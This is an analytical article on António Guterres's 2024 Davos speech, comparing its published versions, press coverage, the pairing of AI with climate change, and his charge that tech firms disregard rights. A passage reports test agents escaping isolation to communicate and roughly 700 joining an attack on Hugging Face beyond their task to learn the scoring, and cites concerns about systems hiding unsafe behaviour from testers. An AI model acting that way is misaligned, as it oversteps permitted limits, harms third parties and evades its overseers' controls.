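# António Guterres's 2024 Davos speech on AI risks and technology companies' profits

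## What Guterres said at Davos, and how it was reported

On 17 January 2024 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He told political and business leaders that climate change and the unchecked development of artificial intelligence were "serious, even existential threats", and that the world had no effective strategy for either. He accused some powerful technology companies of pursuing profit while disregarding human rights. He also asked governments and companies to build a system of AI governance, with the UN bringing them together. AI took up a small part of the speech, but several news outlets devoted their whole story to it.

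Guterres was prime minister of Portugal from 1995 to 2002 and later spent ten years as the UN's High Commissioner for Refugees. He became Secretary-General in January 2017. In that role he runs the UN's staff, can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, and can convene meetings, propose ideas and speak out. But he cannot make rules for states or companies, and he depends on the member states for money.

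On the day of the speech, Guterres also met reporters in Davos with members of his Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts he had convened the previous October. In the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, he says that the UN has "no power and no money", and calls this an enormous advantage because it leaves the organisation with no interests of its own to protect. He adds that the UN does have the legitimacy of including every country and "some convening capacity". A speech is therefore one of his main tools, so its exact wording matters.

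The World Economic Forum is a Swiss-based organisation known mostly for its meeting each January. The 2024 meeting, the 54th, ran from 15 to 19 January under the theme "Rebuilding Trust". The World Economic Forum (2024) reported close to 3,000 participants from 120 countries. AI was hard to avoid there. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group and sat on the Advisory Body, complained to the reporters that they had heard "way too much about AI" that week and that it was on every storefront along the promenade.

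### The speech in order

The UN's press service published the text of the speech as delivered, about 1,420 words, under the title *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*.

Guterres started from the meeting's theme, arguing that the crisis of trust comes from a paradox: climate change and AI "without guard rails" (without rules and safeguards) threaten everyone, yet "we seem powerless to act together". He called these threats "existential" but did not say whether he meant a danger to human survival or, more loosely, to the basic conditions of organised life.

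Guterres discussed climate first, in about 200 words. He said the planet was heading for three degrees of warming. He had seen the retreat of the Himalayan glaciers himself, he said, and some Swiss glaciers had lost a tenth of their volume in two years. He attacked the American fossil fuel industry for a new publicity campaign and called the phase-out of fossil fuels "essential and inevitable".

Guterres then spoke about AI for three sentences, 66 words in all. He said that every new version of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, raises the risk of "serious unintended consequences". He said the technology could do a great deal for development, but noted that the International Monetary Fund had just warned that it would probably worsen inequality. He also said that some powerful tech companies were already pursuing profit with "a clear disregard"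 for human rights, privacy and the effects on society. He named no company and gave no example, but added "This is no secret" before moving to another subject.

The long middle of the speech is about why countries fail to cooperate, which Guterres blamed on geopolitical divisions. He said that rival powers at least had arms control and nuclear hotlines during the Cold War, and that many of those systems had since decayed. He hoped for a "multipolar" order, one with several centres of power, held together by stronger international institutions. He also condemned what he called an epidemic of impunity, citing Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and repeated his call for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza and a two-state solution. On inequality, he quoted the charity Oxfam's estimate that the five richest men had been gaining $14 million an hour since 2020, and he discussed the debts of poor countries.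 He said he was "outraged" that so many "countries and companies" pursued their own narrow interests, a second complaint about companies that covers every industry.

As a remedy, Guterres proposed reforming institutions that dated from the 1940s, including the Security Council and the Bretton Woods system, which includes the IMF and the World Bank. The UN Summit of the Future in September 2024 would consider these reforms and a proposed agreement on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact.

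Guterres returned to AI only near the end of the speech, in a different tone. He acknowledged that the private sector led the field in expertise and resources, and said he needed its "full engagement" in designing a "networked and adaptive" model of governance. He said the UN should play "a central convening role", governments should work urgently with tech companies to manage present risks and watch for future ones, and developing economies should get more access to the technology. Less than 15 minutes earlier, he had accused powerful companies in the same industry of disregarding human rights.

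Guterres devoted about 190 words to AI, or about 13 per cent of the speech, which is close to the share he gave climate. He covered climate in a single passage near the start, but split AI between a short warning and a longer list of requests.

The speech was only part of the session. The Forum's recording, *Achieving Security and Cooperation in a Fractured World*, lasts half an hour and also features Børge Brende, the Forum's president. *Gaza crisis* (2024), a story by the UN's news service that Global Issues republished, reports some of what Guterres added beyond his text. He sounds more hopeful in these remarks. He conceded that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had split the Security Council's permanent members, but said a lot could still be done on the economy, climate and technology.

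### Two published versions

The version of the speech on the Forum's website, *Davos 2024* (2024), differs only slightly, except in the sentence that made the news.

| Passage | Forum text | Delivered text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paradox | "powerless to act" | "powerless to act together" |
| Oil industry campaign | absent | attributed to media reports |
| Who disregards rights | "Powerful tech companies" | "some powerful tech companies" |
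| How they do so | "a reckless disregard" | "a clear disregard" |
| Strategy on climate and AI | "no effective global strategy" | "not yet an effective global strategy" |
| Cold War hotlines and arms control | absent | present |
| Global Digital Compact | absent | present |
| The expert group | "My Advisory Body on AI" | "The Advisory Board I created" |
| Closing appeal | "use your influence" | "I urge you to influence" |

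The delivered text reads like a transcript of live speech. Guterres repeats himself in the first line, gets the name of his own Advisory Body slightly wrong and omits a verb in the last appeal. The UN's regional information centre published the same wording, including these slips, in *The Secretary General* (2024). The Forum text has none of them and appears to come from a prepared script.

The Forum text is probably not the whole script. At one point it moves from people losing faith in "financial and economic systems" to the erosion of "these systems" and then to nuclear disarmament, which makes little sense without the missing lines about the Cold War. News reports also suggest that the text was cut. The Guardian's story, which the Irish site Echo Live reprinted as *Big tech firms recklessly pursuing profits from AI, warns UN secretary general*, quotes both "reckless disregard" and a statement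 that the fossil fuel industry "has just launched" a campaign. The UN's news service quoted both too. The line about the campaign is missing from the Forum text, and the delivered text words it differently. Most likely, a fuller advance script was in circulation and the Forum's editors cut it for their page.

The timing fits as well. *UN Sec.-Gen.: AI development poses serious unforeseen risks* (2024), published by the Azerbaijani agency Report, relayed a story from the Russian agency TASS in which companies "recklessly disregard" human rights. It is time-stamped 10:47 on the day of the speech. If that is Baku time, it was 7:47 a.m. in Davos, hours before Guterres spoke.

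Guterres was therefore slightly gentler on both industries in the hall than on paper. He described the oil campaign as something the media had reported, and he accused only "some" tech companies. He may have intended this, or he may just have been paraphrasing as he read. The difference between "reckless" and "clear" is more noticeable, since a reckless company knows of a danger and takes the chance anyway, while a "clear" disregard is only one that anybody can see. But "some" matters more, because without it the accusation covers powerful tech companies as a class, whereas a few well-documented cases would be enough to prove the spoken version right.

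### What the news reports selected

Many readers saw the harsher wording, "reckless disregard". The Guardian used it, and so did the Italian agency ANSA in *Big Tech profits from AI with disregard for rights* (2024), a day after the speech, when other outlets had already printed the delivered wording. The South African site ITWeb went further and wrote that Guterres had warned of "existential threats" from tech companies' reckless use of AI in pursuit of profit. This combined two separate remarks. He had applied "existential" to AI development without guardrails, and his complaint about profit concerned rights, privacy and social impact.

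Reporters who had the spoken words did not always quote them in full. The trade magazine Computer Weekly, in *UN chief blasts AI companies for reckless pursuit of profit* (2024), quoted "a clear disregard" correctly but started the quotation just after "some" and restored "reckless" in its headline. Dunya News, a Pakistani broadcaster, printed the sentence accurately, but its headline, *Big tech is racing for AI profits with no regard for impact on humans*, also extended the criticism to the whole industry. The American site Common Dreams quoted the sentence with both "some" and "clear", and opened its story with the larger argument that only cooperation between countries could deal with climate and AI.

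Other outlets gave the charge little attention. Arab News, in *Geopolitical rifts preventing world tackling key issues, UN chief tells Davos* (2024), left it out, though it reported his outrage at "countries and companies" in general. The Chinese agency Xinhua's report, which Xalq Qazeti ran as *UN chief urges Gaza ceasefire, actions on climate, AI*, led with the war. So did the UN's own news service, whose full story covered Gaza, debt and fossil fuels before AI. Its short bulletin, *News in Brief 17 January 2024* (2024), covered his Davos appearance without mentioning AI. In New York, his spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, summarised the speech at that day's *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*. He mentioned the paired threats of climate and AI but not the accusation against companies. Reporters at the briefing asked about Iranian missile strikes,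 the Houthis, Cyprus and Gaza, but not about AI.

These choices are defensible, since a war was under way and Guterres spent more of his speech on conflict and the world order than on technology. But they mean that the speech's reputation as an attack on Big Tech comes from one sentence and the editors who put it in their headlines.

The Forum's own summaries were the mildest. Its press release (World Economic Forum, 2024) describes Guterres as "flagging the risks that AI poses to human rights, personal privacy and societies". These three concerns are roughly his, but the release leaves out the companies and their profits and presents the technology itself as the source of the harm. *UN Calls for Urgent Action on Climate, AI at Davos*, on the Indian site Rediff, repeated passages of the release almost word for word. The Forum's daily digest, *Davos 2024 Day 3* (Markovitz, 2024), presents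 Guterres mainly as an advocate of reformed global governance. The Forum also published the text of the speech, including the words "reckless disregard", so it would be unfair to call this suppression. Still, the Forum depends on large companies for its membership and much of its income, and a reader who saw only its summaries would not have learned that the Secretary-General had criticised any of them.

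The response to the speech was almost entirely news coverage, with little substantive commentary. Some of the coverage was second-hand, such as Asia Financial's *UN Chief*, which relayed the Guardian's account. The Guardian included a general reply from the industry alongside the charge, and Common Dreams added the IMF's findings and a warning from Amnesty International, but neither examined whether particular companies had done what Guterres alleged. Bremmer, one of Guterres's appointees, gave the warmest assessment, telling reporters that Guterres deserved credit for pressing the issue since 2017.

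### Other political leaders on AI that week

*From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024) collects remarks on AI by ten speakers at the meeting. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called herself a "tech optimist" and spoke of AI mostly as a race. She said that first movers would be rewarded, that Europe's competitiveness depended on businesses adopting AI, and that Europe "must up its game" while showing the way to responsible use. China's premier, Li Qiang, called AI "a double-edged sword" that could drive scientific and industrial progress but carried risks to security and ethics, and said it must serve the common good.

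Guterres agreed with much of this. He too praised AI's potential, and other leaders shared his wish for global rules. Markovitz reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted regulation that was global and "not just European", and that Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, also called for more effort on AI governance. The view closest to Guterres's on inequality came from a Swiss official, State Secretary Alexandre Fasel, who feared that unequal access to computing resources would open an "AI gap" between countries.

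Guterres called AI an existential threat and accused companies of current wrongdoing. None of the other nine speakers does either in the remarks Whiting quotes. However, her selection is also a Forum product, and she left out Guterres's accusation, so she may also have left out similar remarks by other speakers.

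## AI and climate change as paired threats

Guterres joined AI to climate change in a single sentence at Davos and never defended the pairing directly. Judging from the rest of the speech, his argument ran roughly like this:

1. Climate change and AI without guardrails are both serious threats, and perhaps existential ones.
2. Both cross borders, so no country can deal with either alone.
3. The world has no effective global strategy for either.
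4. The reason is geopolitical division.
5. So only reformed multilateral institutions, in which many countries decide together, can answer them.

Guterres implied the point about borders in a phrase about "global solutions for global challenges" and stated his other points more or less outright. His argument works better for climate than for AI, and it is weakest where he blames geopolitics.

### Two senses of "existential"

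In the strict sense, a threat is existential if it could kill everyone or cause a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. The looser sense, common in politics, covers any danger to the basic conditions of organised life.

The loose sense of "existential" fits climate change. Guterres spoke of droughts, storms, fires and floods, and the UN's estimates are close to his figure of three degrees of warming. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates that current policies would bring 2.8 degrees this century, down from 3.1 in the previous year's edition. Few climate scientists expect warming on that scale to end the human species, though it literally threatens the existence of low-lying island states.

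It is harder to tell which sense he meant for AI, because he did not say how AI would threaten survival. He mentioned inequality, privacy, human rights and unspecified "unintended consequences". Listeners who already feared that machines would escape human control could take him in the strict sense, while those worried about jobs could take him in the loose one. This ambiguity is useful to a diplomat, but it makes the claim too vague to test.

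Guterres (2023) had been more specific in July 2023, six months before the Davos speech. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a huge scale, and called its interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He also noted that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". At Davos, he made the existential claim in his own name, without describing how AI could cause such harm.

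Researchers disagree about whether AI is an existential threat in the strict sense. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not compare AI with climate change. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio later led 96 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The risks it describes include AI helping people develop biological weapons, and future systems hiding unsafe behaviour during tests and undermining human oversight.

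Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, think this kind of talk does harm. In March 2023 they responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the letter's imagined digital minds distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power.

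The objection from Gebru and her colleagues is partly about attention, and that part mostly doesn't apply to Guterres. Most of what he said about AI's dangers concerned the present, and many editors chose his complaint about companies for their headlines, so the word "existential" did not draw attention away from it. Neither the long list of eminent signatures on one side nor the harms that Gebru and her colleagues describe on the other does much to establish how likely extinction is.

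### Does each new generation raise the risk?

Guterres said that "every new iteration of generative AI" raises the risk of serious unintended consequences. He offered no evidence for this in 2024, but later events have given the claim some support.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the non-profit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they went ahead despite recognising that the attack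 was outside their task.

This consequence was serious and unintended, and the chatbots of January 2024 could hardly have produced it. It supports the idea that more capable systems can go wrong in new ways. It does not show that every new version increases the risk, since the investigators studied a single incident involving several models and did not compare one generation with the next. A new version can also be safer than the last if its developer has fixed known faults. Guterres could more defensibly have said that risk rises with capability unless safeguards keep up, because his sentence, taken literally, implies that the guardrails he was asking for could not prevent the increase.

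### Where the comparison holds

The best reason to pair AI with climate change is that both can harm people who had no say in the matter. Burning fossil fuels anywhere warms the whole planet, and Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test. Economists call such harms externalities, and markets alone do little to reduce them.

Acting alone is also expensive in both cases. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. An AI company that delays a product for months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that skips the testing. Each country or company therefore has a reason not to go first, even though they might all prefer that everyone held back.

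But some of AI's harms stay mostly within one country. If a bank's software discriminates against some of its customers, or a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, national law could deal with much of the damage. A careless developer can also hurt itself. Wijk and colleagues mention that the attack on Hugging Face preceded a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. AI companies therefore have a selfish reason to be careful that the owner of a coal plant mostly lacks.

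The evidence for the two threats differs even more. Scientists can measure the physical cause of climate change, and UNEP can even estimate how much warming one country's decision adds, such as about 0.1 degrees for the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Nobody can make comparable measurements or estimates for AI. Bengio and his co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless measures and governments that wait may act too late. Better evidence about AI might not produce action either, since decades of good climate measurements have not been enough to stop emissions from rising.

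Guterres called for the world to phase out fossil fuels but wanted AI to spread, especially to developing economies. Renewable energy can increasingly replace fossil fuels, while no safer substitute offers the same benefits as AI. In 2023 he had quoted a finance-industry estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Lessons from climate policy about eliminating a harmful product are therefore of limited use for AI.

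AI ought to be easier to govern than emissions in one respect, because a small group of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems, whereas nearly everybody on Earth causes some emissions. A few governments could in principle supervise most of these companies. However, Guterres told the Security Council that powerful models were already widely available and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". AI's rapid spread is another obstacle. He said ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Countries took 23 years to get from the first UN climate treaty, in 1992, to the Paris Agreement.

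Guterres did not mention the most direct link between his two threats, AI's heavy use of electricity. He raised it two years later, as Wright (2026) reports in *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint*. A UN study had found that data centres, which run AI and much else, used more electricity in 2025 than all but ten countries.

### How the Forum's experts ranked them

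The World Economic Forum, which hosted Guterres, had published its own ranking of global risks a week before he spoke. For the *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), 1,490 experts from business, government, universities and civil society rated the severity of 34 risks in September and early October 2023.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
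| Extreme weather events | 2 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 11 | 2 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 20 | 3 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 |

The experts ranked AI near the bottom of their list of risks for the next two years, below debt and labour shortages. For the next ten, they ranked it sixth, 23 places higher, and it was the only risk in the top six that was neither environmental nor about false information. By these rankings, Guterres's pairing of AI with climate change was premature as a description of 2024 but reasonable as a forecast, although climate still ranked well ahead.

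The two-year ranking understates the experts' concern about AI because they rated false information separately. When the Forum asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 66 per cent of respondents chose extreme weather and 53 per cent chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation. Guterres did not mention misinformation in his remarks on AI at Davos.

The survey measures opinion, and nearly half of the respondents came from the private sector, so it cannot show that either danger is existential. The World Economic Forum also defined a global risk as something that would harm "a significant proportion" of the world's economy, population or natural resources, which is a much lower threshold than a threat to human survival.

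### What countries had already agreed

Guterres said that the world did "not yet" have an effective global strategy. It did have a strategy for climate, the Paris Agreement, in which countries promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, with each setting its own targets. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. But UNEP still expects 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming even if every country keeps its current pledges. Guterres's description seems fair for climate, since the agreement has done some good but is missing its own goals.

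In early November 2023, about eleven weeks before Davos, 28 countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration on AI at a summit in Britain. The text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, wording close to what Guterres used at Davos. The signatories agreed that many of AI's risks are "inherently international" and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of them. They did not bind themselves to any particular rule, and left each country to develop its own policies.

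The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had welcomed a more detailed set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, as part of the Hiroshima process. Under the code, companies should assess risks before and after release, report on what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Compliance is voluntary (European Commission, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). In December the G7's technology ministers called the result the first successful international framework of its kind, and said they would work on ways to monitor whether companies followed it (G7, 2023).

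Only the EU had agreed on binding rules. In December 2023, negotiators reached a political deal on its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act*. But the final text was not ready when Guterres spoke, and most of the law was due to apply only two years after it entered into force.

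So in January 2024, no AI agreement was global, binding and in force. Guterres was right about that, but he did not mention any of this work.

### Was geopolitics to blame?

"The reason is simple", Guterres said: geopolitical divides prevent countries from coming together. This explanation is plausible, since a government that restrains its AI companies may worry about losing a military as well as a commercial advantage, especially to a rival. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza had also left little goodwill between the great powers.

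Yet the events of the previous few months fit his explanation badly. The United States and China, the two main rivals in AI, both joined the Bletchley Declaration. Their rivalry may explain why it required very little of them, but the members of the G7 are mostly close allies, and their code was voluntary too. The EU agreed on binding rules because its members had long ago given it the power to make law. That supports Guterres's belief in strong institutions, and suggests that friendship between governments is not enough without them.

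Guterres's own speeches contain other explanations. In the climate passage at Davos, he blamed the American fossil fuel industry, a domestic lobby. In 2023 he had told the Security Council that governments faced a "huge skills gap" on AI, and that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. These problems would remain even if the great powers made peace, as would the temptation to let other countries bear the cost of cutting emissions.

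The Cold War example makes his diagnosis look weaker still, because it shows that division alone does not prevent cooperation. Guterres cited the arms control and hotlines of that era as evidence of how far things had slipped since. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as divided as today's powers, but they cooperated because each feared what would happen otherwise. They set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms in 1972.

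Guterres might reply that two superpowers can strike a deal more easily than the many powers of a multipolar world. This is a good answer for climate but a less convincing one for AI, because two countries have most of the leading developers. A bigger problem is checking compliance. Governments owned the missiles and could count many of them from satellites, while private companies own most advanced AI, and software is easy to copy and hide.

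The Cold War is also relevant to Guterres's remedy, multilateral reform. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and missile limits with each other, without a reformed UN. But the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was multilateral, and an international agency inspects the facilities it covers. These cases suggest that a bargain between the main rivals and a wider institution can each help control a dangerous technology, but Guterres claimed more than that for multilateral reform.

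In the discussion after his *Secretary-General's Special Address at the World Economic Forum* at Davos a year later, Guterres told Børge Brende that renewables had become the cheapest way to produce electricity. He expected this to push people towards the right decisions, even for selfish reasons. If he is right, cheap renewables may solve part of the climate problem without the institutional reforms he wanted. Nobody has yet found a comparable solution for AI, where companies would choose a safer system out of self-interest because it was cheap and capable enough.

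### How the pairing developed

Guterres had talked about AI for years before he ranked it with climate change. *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2017) listed seven "threats and tests", with nuclear weapons first and climate change fourth. AI appeared under the sixth, which he called the dark side of innovation, alongside cyberwar and genetic engineering. He worried about its effect on jobs and the social fabric. The Washington Times (2023) reported his recollection in 2023 that only two other leaders had used the term AI in 2017.

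By 2018 Guterres was calling advances in technology, including AI, one of the world's "epochal challenges", as Ynet's *UN chief warns of technology's 'serious dangers'* reported. In the Security Council in July 2023 he treated AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, and mentioned climate change only as a problem AI might help solve. At Davos in 2024 he paired AI and climate change as existential threats.

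A year later at Davos, Guterres built much of his speech around the two threats. He recalled living under "the constant shadow of nuclear annihilation" and said that climate change and ungoverned AI now belonged beside it, because both "threaten to upend life as we know it". The second phrase describes disruption rather than a threat to survival, and it better fits the AI dangers he went on to list: deception, lost jobs, declining trust, harm on the battlefield and inequality.

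In September 2026 Guterres expanded the pair to "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Inequality can ruin societies, but it is hard to see how it could wipe out humanity, so he was now using "existential" even more loosely. On the same occasion, though, he was more specific about the AI threat. According to *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he spoke of losing control over AI, the danger that worries many of the researchers who use "existential" strictly. In November he told the Security Council that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be a recipe for catastrophe, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation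 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had made a similar point there in July 2023, when he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

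## The charge that companies put profit before human rights

Guterres accused "some powerful tech companies" of already chasing profits with "a clear disregard" for people's rights, their privacy and the effects on society. He named none of them and offered no evidence. The charge is about the present, so evidence can largely settle it, whereas the question of whether AI is an existential threat depends largely on forecasts.

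The sentence joins seeking profit, causing harm and disregarding risk in one charge. Companies normally seek profit, and Guterres was willing to work with those that do; a Google executive co-chaired his Advisory Body. Causing harm is more serious, but a careful company can do it by accident. A company disregards a risk when it goes ahead without a reasonable effort to reduce it, despite knowing of the danger or having such plain warning that only deliberate inattention could explain its ignorance.

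Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. The developer caused harm even if it tested for this and missed an unusual case. Its managers also disregarded a risk if testers had reported the problem and they released the chatbot anyway to beat a rival. Outsiders can usually see the profit and often the harm, but rarely what managers knew. The best evidence of disregard therefore tends to come from courts and regulators, which can demand internal documents.

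### The UN's own standard

Guterres did not say what regard for human rights would involve, but the UN already had a standard, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not a treaty and create no legal liability. Under them, every business, whatever its size, has a responsibility to respect human rights over and above obeying national law. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main human rights covenants and the core labour conventions. Privacy is among them. The principles cover only part of Guterres's complaint, because "social impact" is not a right.

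A company should adopt a public policy on human rights and have a way to remedy any harm it causes. It should also carry out "human rights due diligence", a continuing process with four steps. Take a company that plans to sell AI software for ranking job applicants:

1. **Assess.** Before the launch, the company works out whom the software could hurt. It tests whether the rankings put women, older people or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage, and consults applicants as well as the employers who will pay for it.
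2. **Act.** A manager with enough authority and money takes responsibility for the results. If the software marks women down, the company fixes it or does not sell it.
3. **Track.** Once employers are using the software, the company monitors rejection rates and complaints, because customers may use it in ways the tests did not cover.
4. **Communicate.** The company publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

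The company's responsibility also depends on its part in the harm. If its software is biased, the company has caused or contributed to discrimination and should stop doing so. If an employer misuses a sound product to screen out trade union members, the company is linked to the harm only through its customer. It should use whatever leverage it has over the customer, and consider ending the contract if it has none.

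Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had found an experimental recruiting system marking down CVs that contained the word "women's", and that the company had dropped the project. Amazon had built the discriminatory tool for its own benefit, but it showed regard for human rights by abandoning it.

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project has since applied the principles to generative AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the project has published a taxonomy of the human rights risks and that its approach covers suppliers, developers and the organisations that use the systems.

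Under the principles, companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. A company that never looked for harm cannot plead ignorance, because it was responsible for looking. It also cannot offset a violation with good works elsewhere, so AI's "enormous potential" for development, which Guterres praised just before making his charge, is no defence. These standards make the charge easier to prove than it would be in a criminal court. But "clear disregard" suggests indifference to people, and a company can neglect its impact assessments without being indifferent.

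### The evidence in January 2024

The French data protection authority's case against Clearview AI best fits the word "disregard". Clearview, an American company, had collected billions of photographs of people's faces from the internet without their consent and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In November 2021 the French regulator ordered it to stop collecting such data in France and to delete what it had within two months. Clearview did not reply. The regulator fined it €20 million in October 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year for failing to comply. However, Clearview was too small to be one of the powerful companies Guterres was accusing.

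In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely, and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Such recordings are useful for training speech recognition. A senior official at the commission said that Amazon had "sacrificed privacy for profits", which is close to what Guterres said eight months later. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law, and the accusation never went to trial.

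The UN itself reported the gravest case. In 2018 its investigators looking into the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough. Activists had been warning it for years, so the delay looks like more than an accident. However, the case concerns social media, where AI mainly ranks posts, whereas Guterres had just been talking about generative AI when he made the charge.

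Guterres had less evidence against the developers of generative AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, saying it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train ChatGPT. The order was not a final finding, and the authority let the service return about a month later, after OpenAI had improved its privacy notices and added an age check. OpenAI acted only under compulsion, but because it changed its product within weeks, it is hard to argue that it showed clear disregard for human rights.

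Guterres could therefore have defended his charge against "some" companies with real cases, especially on privacy, if he meant the technology industry in general. But the charge went further than the public evidence supported if he meant the companies building generative AI.

### What came out later

Stronger evidence about one of those companies emerged in 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022, before the speech. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that training AI on books was "fair use", a lawful exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic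 settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The size of the settlement proves little, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of a trial. Alsup's ruling is better evidence because he relied on the company's own documents, which suggest that its leaders knew of a lawful route and found it too troublesome. It is less obvious that this was a human rights matter. The Universal Declaration protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work, but publishers own many copyrights, and a right that one company can sell to another is not much like the right to privacy.

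California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges, but has not proved, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, meaning one that a careful company would have expected. To show disregard, the state would need evidence that people at OpenAI saw the danger, or had plain warning of it, and ran the test anyway. METR's investigation does not settle this, since it examined how the agents reasoned rather than what managers knew.

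### What the IMF found about inequality

Guterres named a source for only one of his claims about AI. He said the IMF had "just warned us" that the technology was "very likely to worsen inequality in the world".

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had given the warning three days earlier in a blog post, *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024). She wrote that "in most scenarios, AI will likely worsen overall inequality", and that the net effect was "difficult to foresee". Guterres changed "likely" to "very likely" and left out both qualifications. He also left out her point that governments could change the result. CNN (2024) quoted the rest of her sentence, in which she called rising inequality a trend that policymakers "must proactively address".

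*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Georgieva's post, estimates that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with much of the work. The figure is 26 per cent in low-income countries and about 60 per cent in advanced economies, where AI might harm about half of the exposed workers and make the other half more productive. The exposure figures therefore don't measure job losses. Whiting reports that Gita Gopinath, Georgieva's deputy, told a session at Davos that exposure "doesn't mean it's a bad thing".

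To study inequality, Cazzaniga and colleagues modeled the British economy. They assumed that AI would cut workers' share of national income by 5.5 percentage points, about as much as it fell in Britain between 1980 and 2014. They then varied how much AI raises productivity and how far it "complements" skilled workers, or raises demand for them instead of replacing them.

| Scenario | Inequality in pay | Inequality in wealth | Total output | Total incomes |
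|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI complements workers weakly | falls | rises | up almost 10% | top earners gain |
| AI complements workers strongly | rises | rises | up about 10% | low earners lose 2%, top earners gain almost 8% |
| Strongly, with higher productivity | rises | rises | up 16% | low earners gain 2%, top earners almost 14% |

Pay can become more equal in the first scenario because AI, unlike earlier automation, replaces many tasks that well-paid people do. Wealth becomes less equal in all three scenarios because AI raises the return on capital, most of which the rich own. So "in most scenarios" is a fair summary of the table, but "very likely" is too strong a claim to base on three scenarios for one rich country. The model also leaves out any new taxes or benefits. In the third scenario, everyone's income rises even as inequality grows.

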